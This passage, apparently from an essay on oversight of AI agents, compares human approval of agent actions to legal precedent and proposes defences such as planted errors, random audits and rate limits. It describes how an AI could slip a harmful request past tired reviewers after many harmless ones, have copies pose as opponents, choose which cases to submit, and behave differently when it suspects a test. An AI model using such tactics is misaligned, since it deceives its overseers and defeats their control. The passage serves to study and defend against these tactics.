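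An AI could exploit a review system by asking many harmless questions before a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, a cautious system sent 88% of harmless actions for review. After 50 harmless actions, a dangerous action had a 40% chance of getting through. With a system that sent only 26% for review, that chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. A sales AI could do the same by asking 50 harmless questions about fan belts, then a harmful one about an excavator.

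Fatigue is especially harmful when approvals turn into precedents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they approve AI agents' actions. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. If the system had recorded each approval as a precedent, those mistakes would have carried over to later cases.

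A company can check whether its reviewers are getting tired by planting known errors and seeing whether they catch them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests this, along with comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions and dropping productivity targets that discourage careful reading. A reviewer who misses a planted error needs a break or fewer cases, and another reviewer should recheck that day's permissions before any of them becomes a precedent.

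One careful precedent can answer a hundred later questions, so a strict limit on the AI's submissions is more practical than it sounds. But the AI could save its submissions for cases where it expects permission, so reviewers should keep part of their time for cases they choose themselves or draw at random.

### Opponents, penalties and slow courts

Most of the legal safeguards developed where the number of cases was limited and the people involved had something to lose. An AI with many copies changes those conditions.

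| Safeguard | What it limits | What it needs | Effect of speed and many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Slanted descriptions | Someone who fears a penalty | A copy has no licence or career to lose |
| Retroactive loss of a ruling | Omitted facts | Later checks, and someone to pay | Full logs make checking easier, but many sales may already depend on the ruling |
| Opposing brief | Omitted facts and weak arguments | An independent critic with the evidence | Briefs become cheap, but copies may share blind spots |
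| Ban on friendly suits | Staged cases | An outsider who notices | Copies can pose as opponents |
| Ban on erasing rulings | Buried precedents | A store that the AI can't edit | Little effect |
| Random audit | Cases never submitted | Access to the whole log | More actions mean a larger sample to check the same share |
| Stricter reading | Private distinguishing | Quick answers from reviewers | Doubtful cases pile up |

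Penalties are the hardest condition to replace. A lawyer who misleads a court can be disbarred, and a taxpayer who lies under oath can go to prison. Shutting down one copy of an AI has no comparable effect if another copy continues its work under the same precedents. The company that runs the AI can lose money, so it could sign each submission, as the taxpayer does. But the company also profits from silence, and a person who signs hundreds of submissions a day will soon stop reading them. Suspending a misleading precedent for every copy at once would help more, and software can do that faster than any court.

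Slow procedures also protect courts. Roach's landlord had to find a willing tenant and wait for a trial, and a taxpayer has to pay a fee for a letter ruling. An AI could prepare a thousand friendly disputes or test submissions in an afternoon. Its designers would have to recreate the delay by limiting how many precedents can take effect each week, or by making new ones provisional until reviewers have seen how the AI applies them. Real users would then have to wait longer for useful rulings.

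An auditor could also test fresh copies of the working AI, which a court cannot do with a lawyer. The auditor would give the copies the same repair files and compare what they submit when the ruling will be binding with what they submit when it won't, as in the proposed experiment. The copies may suspect a test, so the auditor should use real files from past sales and compare the results with the submissions the AI actually made.
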